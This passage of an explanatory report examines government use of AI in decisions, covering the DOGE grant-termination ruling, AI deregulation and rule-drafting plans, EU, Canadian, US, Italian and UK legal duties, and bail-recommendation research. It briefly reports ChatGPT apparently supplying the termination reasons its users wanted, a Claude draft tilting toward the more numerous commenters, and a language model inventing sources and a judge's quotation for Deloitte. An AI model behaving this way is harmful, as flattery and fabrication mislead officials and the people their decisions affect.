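In a 143-page opinion on 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs without a trial, on three grounds. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by cancelling grants because of the views it saw in them. It had also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by using "the mere presence of particular, protected characteristics to disqualify grants" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*, 2026). She also found that Congress had given DOGE no authority over the grants.

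None of these grounds depends on the use of AI. The terminations would have been just as unlawful if Fox had read every application himself and sorted them by the same criteria, and DOGE would have lacked the authority to cancel the grants even if ChatGPT had classified every one perfectly. The ruling therefore does not forbid agencies to use a chatbot in decisions about grants. It also does not settle how much checking would be enough if an agency with proper authority used a chatbot to apply a lawful criterion.

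The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint, a defence other agencies may be tempted to try. McMahon compared this to the comedian Flip Wilson's line "The devil made me do it", according to the law blog SDNY Blog, and wrote that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument for purposes of this project". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, and nobody had meaningfully reviewed whether the reasons made sense.

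McMahon also suggested that ChatGPT may have supplied grounds for termination because the repeated requests implied that its users wanted them. Language models do tend to give users the answers they seem to want, which researchers call sycophancy, but McMahon inferred it here from how poor the reasons were. A direct test would be to resubmit the same 1,162 descriptions with a neutral question and count how many answers change.

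The judge ordered the government to withdraw every termination notice and barred it from giving the money to anyone else. She did not order it to pay the grantees, and the Authors Guild warns that they may need to sue separately in the Court of Federal Claims to get the money. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit is considering the case. In August McMahon set aside 2.5% of the grant money for a possible award of lawyers' fees. The plaintiffs' lawyers had asked for 15%.

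### Plans to write and repeal regulations faster

A US agency that wants to issue or repeal a regulation normally has to publish a proposal, invite public comments, consider them and then publish a final rule with its reasons, which can take years. Officials in the Trump administration have presented AI as a way to shorten this process, and DOGE proposed using a language model to help rescind half of all federal regulations.

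Mike Silver, a critic of the DOGE plan, gives the fullest account of it in *AI for Federal Rulemaking*. He wrote rules for more than 12 years at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of the two agencies that piloted DOGE's tool. Silver draws on slides that *The Washington Post* published in the summer of 2025. According to the slides, repealing one section of a regulation takes 36 staff hours, 30 for lawyers and 6 for policy analysts. The "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" would reduce this to 2.4 hours, a saving of 93%. The tool would make a first pass, which a lawyer would then review.

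The other pilot was at the Department of Housing and Urban Development, where the tool reportedly completed decisions on 1,083 sections in under two weeks. If each decision had taken the full 2.4 hours, the department would have needed about 2,600 staff hours, or about 32 people working full time for two weeks. Counting the people who took part would therefore be a simple way to check how much review there was. *Wired* also reported on SweetREX, another AI deregulation tool at the department, which Silver mentions only in passing.

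Silver objects mainly to the estimate that the entire process would take 36 hours without AI. Silver helped write a 2013 rule that bars lenders from tying loan officers' pay to interest rates. Writing it took seven lawyers and economists more than a year of nearly full-time work. Repealing a rule takes fewer people than writing one, but it is easy to miss that this rule softens a much stricter statute, which would apply automatically after a repeal. A tool that looked only for burdensome text could recommend the repeal and leave lenders worse off.

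The Transportation Department went further by planning to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, the news organisation ProPublica reported in January 2026 (summarised in Ascher, 2026, *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*). Officials believed that AI could do 80% to 90% of the writing. The department's general counsel said it should take no more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule out of Gemini, and also said, "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone." One supporter of the plan dismissed the detailed justifications in existing rules as "word salad". Some staff feared that their job would shrink to proofreading, and officials spoke of people monitoring "AI-to-AI interactions".

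There is a reasonable case for using AI to speed up rulemaking. Silver calls the present process laborious and turgid, and says a rule can take a decade or more to develop. The bureau's 2017 rule on payday lending drew over 1.4 million comments, which took many contractors to process. Silver would gladly have AI sort such comments. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, the law professor Cary Coglianese recalls when contractors photocopied comments and clipped them into piles.

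But Gemini speeds up only the drafting. Final rules often run to hundreds of pages. At two minutes a page, an official needs ten hours to read a 300-page draft that took 20 minutes to generate, and longer to check it. Ascher's second essay, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), concludes that an agency should produce only as much AI text as its staff have time to review. Some claims are also much harder to verify than others. A lawyer can check whether a rule is consistent with one court case, but checking it against all relevant precedent means repeating most of the research.

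Courts may strike down a rule whose reasons are faulty, so an agency that drafts a rule months faster could then spend years defending it in litigation. Ascher argues that an agency that only proofreads a model's output may also fail its duty to consider the evidence and the comments. No court had tested that argument when Ascher made it in February 2026. Ascher works for the advocacy group Governing for Impact and relies on ProPublica for the officials' words, but the quotations are specific enough to show what the department's leaders hoped to gain.

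It is harder to establish which rules these plans have produced. In its slides, DOGE credited its tool with "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In April 2026, Ascher still described the Gemini project as something the department was reportedly planning. Agencies have reported other tools, including one at the Treasury that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents. A published rule does not necessarily show whether a model wrote it, so readers of the official record cannot count AI-drafted rules or compare them with the rest.

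### An AI-drafted rule beside the real one

One experiment did make such a comparison, using a Transportation Department rule. In *AI-Generated Regulation*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Raso (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the department's 2021 proposal on refunds for delayed baggage, along with the public comments on it, and asked for a final rule. Of the roughly 29 comments, 14 came from airlines and four from consumer groups. Raso then repeated the exercise with comments from only four organisations, two for the airlines and two for travellers.

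| Issue | Department's proposal | Department's final rule | AI draft, all comments | AI draft, four organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before a refund is due, domestic flight | 12 hours | 12 hours | 18 hours | 12 hours |
| Delay before a refund is due, international flight | 25 hours | 15 hours, or 30 if the flight lasts over 12 hours | 30 hours | 15 hours |
| Clock starts when | the passenger can leave the plane | the passenger can leave the plane | the passenger reports the bag missing | the passenger can leave the plane |
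| Clock can stop when | the passenger learns that the bag is ready at the airport | the passenger collects the bag or the airline delivers it | the passenger learns that the bag is ready at the airport | the passenger has the bag, or learns that it is at a place the passenger chose |

Every change Claude made to the proposal favoured the airlines when it was given all the comments, but its draft moved close to the rule the department had adopted when it was given the balanced set. Raso infers that the number of comments on one side influenced the model's output, whereas an agency is supposed to weigh the arguments in them.

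The drafts also handled arguments differently. Airlines had complained that they could not return bags in time on routes with few flights. The department answered that airlines could hire couriers. It also told the consumer groups that a very short deadline might backfire, because an airline that already owes the refund has less reason to hurry. Claude's draft cited the airlines' operational difficulties and lengthened the deadlines. Raso found the draft's reasons cursory throughout, with some issues missing, and concluded that it would not have saved the department's staff significant time. The draft's summaries of the comments were better and generally captured the major points.

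This is limited evidence about the effect of the number of comments. The smaller set contained less airline text as well as fewer airlines, and a language model's answers vary from one run to the next. The department's final rule is also a policy choice, so a different draft is not necessarily worse. A better test would add copies of the same comment, which would raise the count without changing the arguments.

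The result also comes from an old model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024, and Raso expected later models to improve. Current models write long and detailed documents, so the complaint about cursory drafts is probably mostly out of date. The tilt towards the more numerous side needs retesting, because a model that writes better could make the same tilt harder to notice. Ascher's second essay reports an encouraging observation from 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a standing instruction to be candid, generally declined to argue legal positions that were objectively wrong. The essay also proposes a test that agencies could run themselves, in which a model summarises the comments on a past rule and the agency compares the summary with the analysis its staff wrote at the time.

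If the number of comments does sway a model, companies and campaigners have a reason to flood an agency with them, and AI makes them easy to write. Officials could also use a model to keep comments out. Jonathan Walter, of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, raised this risk on the panel that Government Executive covered. He said DOGE's staff could as easily have had an AI tool ignore every comment that mentions race or gender, but he gave no example of an agency that had done so.

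### The Deloitte report with invented sources

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report by the consulting firm Deloitte, for which it had agreed to pay A$440,000. The report examined the computer system behind automatic penalties for jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. Its footnotes cited research that does not exist, and it attributed a made-up quotation to a federal judge's ruling on Robodebt.

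Neither the firm nor the department caught this before publication. Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed it when he read the report. The report credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, with a book that Rudge had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. Rudge then found up to 20 errors and alerted the press. In October the department published a corrected version with a disclosure that Deloitte had used a language model from OpenAI. Deloitte repaid the final instalment of its fee.

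The department said that the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed. If so, the sources Deloitte deleted had not been supporting its conclusions. The discovery depended on luck, since Rudge happened to know the supposed author's work, but a clerk with a library catalogue could have found in minutes that the book did not exist. More capable models are still likely to cite real sources that do not support their claims, and those errors take much longer to check for.

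### How these failures differ from those of scoring systems

Written reasons used to be some evidence that a person had looked at the case. If Fox had spent five minutes on each of the 1,162 grants, writing the reasons would have taken him about 97 hours, and he would have had to read something about every project. ChatGPT removed that work. The law professor Bridget Dooling, whom Ascher quotes, warns writers, "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." An auditor who finds a reason in every row of a spreadsheet can no longer assume that anyone considered each row. Signs of disagreement would be better evidence, such as reasons that an official corrected or recommendations that an official refused.

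The criterion has also become much easier to change. Amsterdam's label "investigation worthy" was vague too, but the city had to build and test a model around it before using it. Fox set his criterion by typing one line into a chatbot. Anyone with an account can do the same and reword the line until they get the answers they want, without a contract, a test or a signature. Ascher recommends that officials ask a model for the main objections before it reaches a conclusion, avoid prompts that contain the desired answer and put the same question more than once. A careful prompt for the grants would have defined DEI, asked for evidence on both sides and allowed "unclear" as an answer. It would have shown how little the descriptions could support, though it would not have fixed the legal faults.

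An investigator who has an old scorecard and the old data can recalculate a past score. With a commercial chatbot this may be impossible, because its answers vary and its provider may have replaced the model. The official's prompt and the chatbot's answer may then be the only evidence of how the decision was made. Ascher therefore wants the people who review an AI draft to have the prompts. In the grants case, the prompt was more useful to the court than any explanation from the government, because it stated the criterion in plain words. If Fox had kept only the final list of grants, the plaintiffs would have had far less evidence to counter letters about a new direction for the agency's funds.

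## Finding the legal duties that apply to a tool

General law, such as the constitutional rights at issue in the humanities-grants case, applies whatever software an official uses. Newer laws add duties for certain AI systems, but they use different tests and leave gaps. A designer who looks only at the EU's AI Act may wrongly conclude that a tool has no legal duties at all. It is safer to start from the decision and ask four questions in order:

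1. Does the tool concern an individual?
2. Does the law list its use as high-risk?
3. Does its output settle the decision in practice?
4. Must the authority give reasons?

A "no" removes some duties, but the remaining questions still need an answer.

### Does the tool concern an individual?

Most of the special rules protect identifiable people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a tool processes personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. The AI Act's entry on public benefits covers only tools that evaluate "natural persons", meaning human beings rather than companies. It therefore doesn't cover a tool that checks companies' claims for reimbursement, even though a wrong refusal could ruin a small firm.

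The GDPR's rule on automated decisions usually does not apply to tools that advise on policy. When an authority uses a tool to summarise public comments, for example, it is not deciding anything about the people who wrote in. The tool may still process their names and personal stories, so the GDPR's general duties on lawful use and security apply.

### Is the use on the EU's high-risk list?

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, including risk management, logging and human oversight. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, contains the full list. It covers tools that

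- evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, or help to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them
- decide on admission to schools and universities, or recruit and evaluate staff
- rank emergency calls
- assess evidence or a person's risk of offending for the police
- help to examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits
- help courts to research the law and apply it to the facts.

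The software must also meet the Act's definition of an AI system, which requires it to infer from its input how to generate an output. Software that only applies fixed rules may fall outside this definition. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a voting-advice questionnaire with fixed scoring. Robodebt's averaging was also a fixed calculation, so a similar European system might fall outside the Act even though the list mentions reclaiming benefits.

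A tool stays on the list even if an official is involved, because classification depends on the provider's intended purpose. The European Commission treats human oversight as a duty that follows from high-risk status. A provider can exempt a listed tool if it does not materially influence the outcome and does one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or prepares for an assessment. No exemption is available if the tool profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or economic situation.

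The Commission reads the exemption for preparatory work narrowly. A tool that points an official to the relevant legal provisions may qualify, but one that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case cannot. Providers cannot qualify by splitting a tool into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission assesses the combined system.

The European Commission's *Essential Services* page applies these tests to benefits. A tool that flags applications for possible fraud is high-risk even if a case handler then investigates, as with Amsterdam's Smart Check. A chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular application is also high-risk. A chatbot that only looks up facts, such as the applicant's age, is exempt. So is a tool that summarises medical reports, as long as the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding.

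This treatment of summaries is hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft. According to the guidelines, a tool that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" does more than a narrow procedural task. A summary is similarly selective because it leaves out whatever the model treats as unimportant. If it omits a diagnosis and the case handler never opens the report, the summary has influenced the outcome. An office that relies on the exemption should be able to prove that its staff read the reports.

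The guidelines are still a draft, and they do not bind courts. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from a privacy-software company, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. According to the guide, supervisory authorities will probably start from the Commission's interpretation, so a provider who departs from it needs a well-documented reason.

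### When the EU duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for uses listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

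Under the amended rule, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the duties generally apply to a tool already in use on 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. But if the tool is high-risk and intended for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design hasn't changed.

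A benefits office that introduces a scoring tool in November 2027 could therefore run it until August 2030 without meeting the high-risk duties, while an office that introduces the same tool in January 2028 must comply from the first day. The rule gives authorities a reason to launch early, and the people they score in the meantime have less protection.

An office that uses a language model should not count on the later date. The AI Act's preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which includes an unplanned change that affects compliance with the Act's requirements. Replacing the underlying model could well have that effect, and providers often replace models.

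### Policy-level advice and other gaps in the list

Annex III of the EU AI Act has no entry for drafting policy options, summarising public comments or recommending which regulations to repeal. The entry on elections comes closest, but it covers tools meant to influence how people vote. A ministry could use a language model to draft a national benefits reform without triggering any of the high-risk duties, all of which apply to a tool that recommends whether one person should receive the benefit.

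The high-risk list also omits some tools that advise on individuals. The European Union regulation gives tools that score applications for public permits and licences as an example of AI systems that are not high-risk, although it warns that bias in them can restrict people's rights. The amendment lets providers and deployers of these tools process sensitive data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias, but it does not add the tools to the list.

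There is a case for not applying the Act's full set of duties to policy advice. An elected body can debate a policy before anyone loses money, and the duties would be heavy for a tool that helps to write a memo. But debate is a weak safeguard when nobody knows which options or objections the tool left out. The Act's remaining duties do little about this. Providers and deployers must support their staff's understanding of AI. An authority that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Most ministries would qualify for that exception by having an official read and approve the paper.

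The Commission can add uses to the list, but only within the list's eight existing areas and only if they are at least as risky as the listed uses. One area is "administration of justice and democratic processes", which might be wide enough to include a tool that summarises comments. A tool that drafts options for a bus budget would be harder to fit in. By August 2028 the Commission must report on whether the list needs new areas.

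### Canada and the United States grade the effect

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds most federal departments. It covers any technology that assists or replaces the judgment of a human decision-maker, so having an official sign the decision does not exempt a department. It also covers tools that apply fixed rules, which the EU's definition of AI may exclude. The directive applies only if the tool contributes to an administrative decision about a client, which can be a person or a business. It does not cover advice on a new rule or budget.

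Before using a tool, the department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the tool's design, data and effects. The answers produce a score, expressed as a percentage of the maximum, and the score sets the impact level.

| Level | Score | Expected effect | Who may take the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system or a person |
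| II | 26–50% | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | The system or a person |
| III | 51–75% | High, difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A person |

From level II upwards, the department must also have experts review the tool. A graded scale matches duties to harm better than a list does, because it can cover a new use without a new entry. The scale's weakness is that the department fills in the questionnaire about its own tool, and strong safeguards lower the score. Anyone checking an assessment should look at the answers as well as the final level.

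The US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It treats AI as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A recommendation that an official adopts can count as such a basis. Agencies must test high-impact tools before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the operators and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had one year to put these practices in place. An agency's chief AI officer can waive them for a particular use.

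The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it would not cover a state system such as Michigan's MiDAS. Its test could in principle cover advice on policy, for example when an agency relies on a model to decide which safety rules to repeal. But the agency can answer that the model was only one input among many, and outsiders would struggle to disprove this.

### Does the output settle the decision in practice?

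Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An authority cannot safely assume that an official's signature takes its tool outside this rule, because of a December 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA.

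SCHUFA had calculated a score for how likely a person was to repay debts, and a lender relied on it when it refused them a loan. The person asked SCHUFA for details of the calculation. SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

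The Court of Justice was concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The duty to explain automated decisions would not apply to SCHUFA, and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The same gap could arise when an authority buys scores from a company. The case concerned a private contract, but Article 22 also binds public bodies, so the reasoning probably applies to them too. It is less certain that Article 22 covers scores that only select people for investigation, because someone would have to show that the investigation itself affected them significantly. The Dutch parents whose payments stopped during a review would have had a strong argument that it did.

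The Court did not say how often an official must follow a score before the score counts as the decision. If officials accept 980 of a tool's 1,000 recommendations, that rate alone does not show whether the tool is very accurate or the officials are not checking. Guidelines from European data protection authorities require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. An office should therefore record what else its officials consulted and how long they had to decide.

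If a tool is found to take the decision, a public authority can still use it lawfully under a statute that authorises the automated decision and contains suitable safeguards. Without such a statute, the authority would usually have to change the procedure, because people who need a benefit can rarely consent freely. The Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in November 2025, so designers should check the current text.

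#### The Italian teacher cases

Italian courts developed their own rules from a dispute over teacher recruitment and transfers. Under a 2015 school reform, the education ministry used an algorithm to manage an extraordinary recruitment plan, including assignments and transfers, and teachers challenged the results. The regional administrative court in Lazio reasoned that an algorithm could never provide the guarantees of a fair administrative procedure.

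The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, disagreed. In judgment 2270 of April 2019, it accepted automation for standardised procedures that use objectively verifiable data and leave no room for discretion. It also required that a judge be able to assess whether every component of the automated process was correct. The Lazio court nevertheless repeated its objection in September.

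In December the Council of State set out general conditions in judgment 8472, and saw no reason in principle to confine algorithms to decisions without discretion. Galetta and D'Ancona trace three principles to this judgment:

- **Knowability.** People can learn that an algorithm is in use and understand its logic. The authority must provide the source code as well as an explanation that ordinary citizens can follow.
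- **Non-exclusivity.** An official must be able to check the automated decision and then validate or refute it.
- **Non-discrimination.** The authority must correct inaccurate data, reduce the risk of errors and prevent discriminatory effects.

The court relied partly on the GDPR and partly on Italian administrative law, including the duty to give reasons. These principles apply to tools that follow fixed rules as well as to those that use machine learning. A tool like Robodebt, which might fall outside the AI Act, would still have to meet them.

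Article 30 of the 2023 Public Contracts Code made the principles part of procurement law, and some scholars argue that they could protect people in other areas too. Article 14 of Law 132 of 2025 goes further, requiring public administrations that use AI to ensure that interested parties know how it works and that its use is traceable. AI may only support the official, who remains solely responsible for the measure. Because the article covers administrative activity in general, it could apply to an options paper that the AI Act does not cover.

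#### The United Kingdom

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the United Kingdom's version of Article 22 in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Authorities may take such decisions more freely than before, but tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. For any significant solely automated decision, authorities must inform the person affected, let them comment on the decision and contest it, and provide human intervention on request.

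An authority with discretion must not fetter it, whether or not the decision is automated. Under this older rule, the authority may have a policy but must remain willing to consider exceptions. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a company had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each. The ministry refused the company an investment grant because ministry policy excluded items under £25. The House of Lords upheld the refusal because officials had listened to the company's arguments, but said that an authority must not "shut its ears" to someone with something new to say.

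Much like the £25 limit, a score threshold is lawful as a guide if the official can and does consider reasons to depart from it. An interface that lets the official proceed only by accepting the recommendation would break the rule.

In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to extract gravel because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the decision because he had in effect let the agriculture minister make it. An official who always follows an advisory tool is open to the same challenge, since no statute gives the tool the power to decide either. The rule can also apply to policy-level choices. If the county in the Route 14 example were in England and its officer treated the tool's top option as final, a passenger group could argue that the county had never exercised its discretion.

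### Must the authority give reasons?

Duties to give reasons vary between countries and can cover advice that no AI law mentions. Italy's general law on administrative procedure requires reasons for individual decisions but exempts rules and other general measures, so it leaves much the same gap as the AI Act. English law has no general duty to give reasons, but statutes and fairness require them in many cases. English authorities that consult the public must also conscientiously consider the responses, which affects any tool that summarises them.

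In the United States, the duty clearly covers policy. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", so an agency must examine the relevant data, respond to significant public comments and explain its choice. Whether a human has to do this work is now in dispute.

Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, argue that the law requires substantive human involvement. One of their grounds is that agencies basing a rule on a mathematical model already have to explain its assumptions and defend its method. They reason by analogy that an agency using a language model should explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the output and why it considers the results reliable.

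They argue more broadly that Congress expected agencies to deliberate. The statute allows an agency to adopt a rule only after "consideration" of the material the public has submitted. A federal appeals court has warned that an agency may breach this duty if it relies on "severely skewed" staff summaries. DOGE's deregulation plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review a proposal and 0.01 seconds for each comment. At that speed, one person would get through the 1.4 million comments on the payday lending rule in under four hours.

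Ascher and Lewis also point out that officials must not approach a rule with an "unalterably closed mind". They say no challenge has ever met this standard, but suggest that AI could change that because a prompt can make a model incapable of questioning the agency's premise. This is their weakest argument, since the official who signs the rule can still have an open mind.

The contrary view is that the law regulates an agency's reasons and procedures, not who writes the text. Officials have long signed documents that staff and contractors drafted. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said that courts should not normally probe how an official reached a decision. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), it barred courts from adding rulemaking procedures that the statute does not require. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that agencies' use of machine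 learning can fit comfortably within existing legal limits, though they wrote before today's language models. On this view, a court should uphold a sound rule with sound reasons even if a model wrote all of it.

In an earlier ruling in the *Morgan* litigation, from 1936, the Supreme Court said that "the one who decides must hear", but also allowed "competent subordinates" to sift and analyse the evidence. An agency can compare a model to such a subordinate, though the official would still have to consider the model's output and would need some basis for trusting it.

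Progress in AI weakens only one of the two main arguments. Ascher and Lewis list invented facts, flattery of the user and trouble with long documents among the reasons to distrust language models, and that case becomes weaker as models improve. The argument about deliberation does not depend on errors, because even a good summary does not replace an official's own consideration of the comments. It does assume that "consideration" must be done by a person, which courts have yet to decide.

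Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional and leave open how far it applies when officials do substantial work of their own. An agency can prepare for either outcome by having a named official review the main objections and documenting how it tested the model. These steps are a modest burden compared with losing a rule in court.

### The four questions applied to three tools

The table assumes that an official signs the final decision. The benefit score predicts whether an individual claim is fraudulent, the comment summariser condenses responses to a proposed regulation, and the options drafter is like the Route 14 tool.

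| Question | Benefit score | Comment summariser | Options drafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it concern an individual? | Yes | Not as the subject of a decision, but comments may contain personal data | Usually not |
| Is the use listed or graded as high-risk? | EU: yes, if the software meets the definition of AI. Canada: covered, at a level set by the assessment. US federal agencies: yes, if the score is a principal basis for the decision | EU and Canada: no. US: only if the summary is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | EU and Canada: no. US: only if the draft is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects |
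| Does the output settle the decision in practice? | It may if officials rarely look beyond the score. An EU authority then needs a statute with safeguards, and a UK authority must offer human intervention | Article 22 does not apply, but the official may never consider an objection that the summary omits | Article 22 does not apply. In the UK, treating the top option as final may fetter discretion |
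| Must the authority give reasons? | Usually, to the claimant | US: yes, including answers to significant comments. UK: it must conscientiously consider the responses | US federal rules: yes. Italy: not for general measures. England: depends on the statute and on fairness |

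## Choosing the form of the advice and organising the official's review

Many of the legal duties assume that an official can depart from the tool's advice. The form of the advice and the way the office organises the review both affect how often officials do so and whether they do it in the right cases.

### Four forms of advice

A tool can give an official a score, a recommendation, several unranked options, or evidence for and against each option. The table shows an example of each for a benefit claim that does not match the employer's records.

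| Form | What the official sees | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | "Risk of error: 0.72" | Leaves the choice of action to the official | Officials may draw the line in different places |
| Recommendation | "Suspend payment" | Fast, and similar cases get similar advice | Combines a prediction with a policy choice that the official may not notice |
| Options without a ranking | Suspend payment, ask for payslips, call the employer or pay as claimed | Keeps milder actions in view | Takes longer, and the list may be incomplete |
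| Evidence for and against each option | The same four actions, each with facts from the file on both sides | The official has to weigh the facts | Slowest to use, and the tool still selects the facts |

Most of the research evidence is about recommendations. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) uses a scale of ten levels of automation. At level 2 the computer offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. Many of the studies the survey covers tested only tools that made one suggestion for the user to accept or reject.

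The fourth form is "evaluative AI", which the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Miller argues that a recommendation takes control away from the person, who then either follows it blindly or ignores it. In his approach, the person instead proposes a hypothesis and the tool supplies evidence for and against it. A caseworker might suspect that an employer reported wages a month late. The tool would show that the disputed sum equals last month's wages, which supports the suspicion, and that the employer reported on time for other staff, which counts against it.

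Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of this approach in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). Participants who used it made more accurate decisions and relied less on the tool than those given recommendations, but they were slightly more likely to disregard the tool when it was right. The approach also needs an official with the time and knowledge to form a hypothesis.

### What a recommendation adds to a score

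Kentucky's bail system is a rare case in which officials were given a score first and recommendations later. After an arrest, a court employee interviews the defendant and phones a judge, who decides within a few minutes whether the defendant must pay money to leave jail. From March 2011, the employee calculated a risk score from 12 yes-or-no questions. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and a prior felony conviction added 1. The employee told the judge only whether the risk was low (0–5 points), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24).

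In June 2011 a state law added a recommendation that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail ("lenient bail" in the research). The law did not change the score and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

The legislature wanted a large change. About 90% of cases fell into the low and moderate groups, but judges had granted lenient bail in only 32% of all cases. A recommendation that matched existing practice would have covered only scores below 4, instead of below 14. The choice between those two cutoffs was a policy decision, because the risk scores were compatible with both.

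Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed about 131,000 of these cases. Among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, the share given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31%. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation.

That increase may overstate the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, and some may have been hearing the risk level for the first time. To separate the two effects, Albright compared defendants just below and just above each cutoff between risk levels. These defendants had almost the same score but different labels.

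| Line between risk levels | Gap in lenient bail before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and moderate (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 percentage points | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Moderate and high (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 percentage points | 12.7 | 6.2 |

Only the upper line separates people with a recommendation from people without one. The gap in lenient bail at that line grew by 6.2 percentage points. This is a relative increase of about 40%, because judges gave lenient bail to 16% of defendants who scored 14 points.

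The gap at the lower line gives an estimate of how often judges used the risk levels before the law. Defendants on both sides of that line received the same recommendation, so the gap between them comes from the label. The gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases and that the label was new in the other 20%. At the upper line, the label could account for a gap of at most 6.5/0.8 = 8.1 points, so its wider use explains at most 0.2 × 8.1 = 1.6 points of the change. The recommendation itself accounts for the remaining 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase in lenient bail of 30% to 40% for defendants near the upper line.

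Albright also looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could see that these people were low-risk without the label, yet the rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

#### Protection from blame

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the harm a mistake does to the judge. Everyone can see the mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can find out whether a detained defendant would have caused no trouble. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that lending and mental health care have the same imbalance, which pushes decision-makers towards harsher decisions.

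In Albright's model, judges compare how much trouble they expect each choice to cause them. Suppose a judge expects a 20% chance of misconduct after release and a 50% chance that money bail will keep the defendant in jail. The judge counts misconduct as a visible mistake worth 4 units of trouble, and detention as 1 unit. The expected trouble is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for release and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for money bail, so the judge sets money bail. If the recommendation halves the blame for a mistake, the expected trouble from release falls to 0.4 and release becomes the better choice for the judge, although the predicted chance of misconduct is still 20%.

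The model predicts the increase that Albright found, whereas a theory in which recommendations only convey information predicts no change for judges who already knew the risk level. But Albright's study did not measure blame. Judges may also have deferred to the legislature, or followed the recommendation because it was easier, since they had to give a reason only when they departed from it. A recommendation from a software company might offer less protection than one from a state law.

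Other evidence supports the more general conclusion that recommendations change decisions. Albright cites research which found that when officials miscalculated the sentence recommended by US sentencing guidelines, the errors affected the sentences judges imposed. Albright also cites a study in which release rates at the US immigration enforcement agency fell by half after its tool stopped recommending release, though the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

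#### Who benefited from the recommendation

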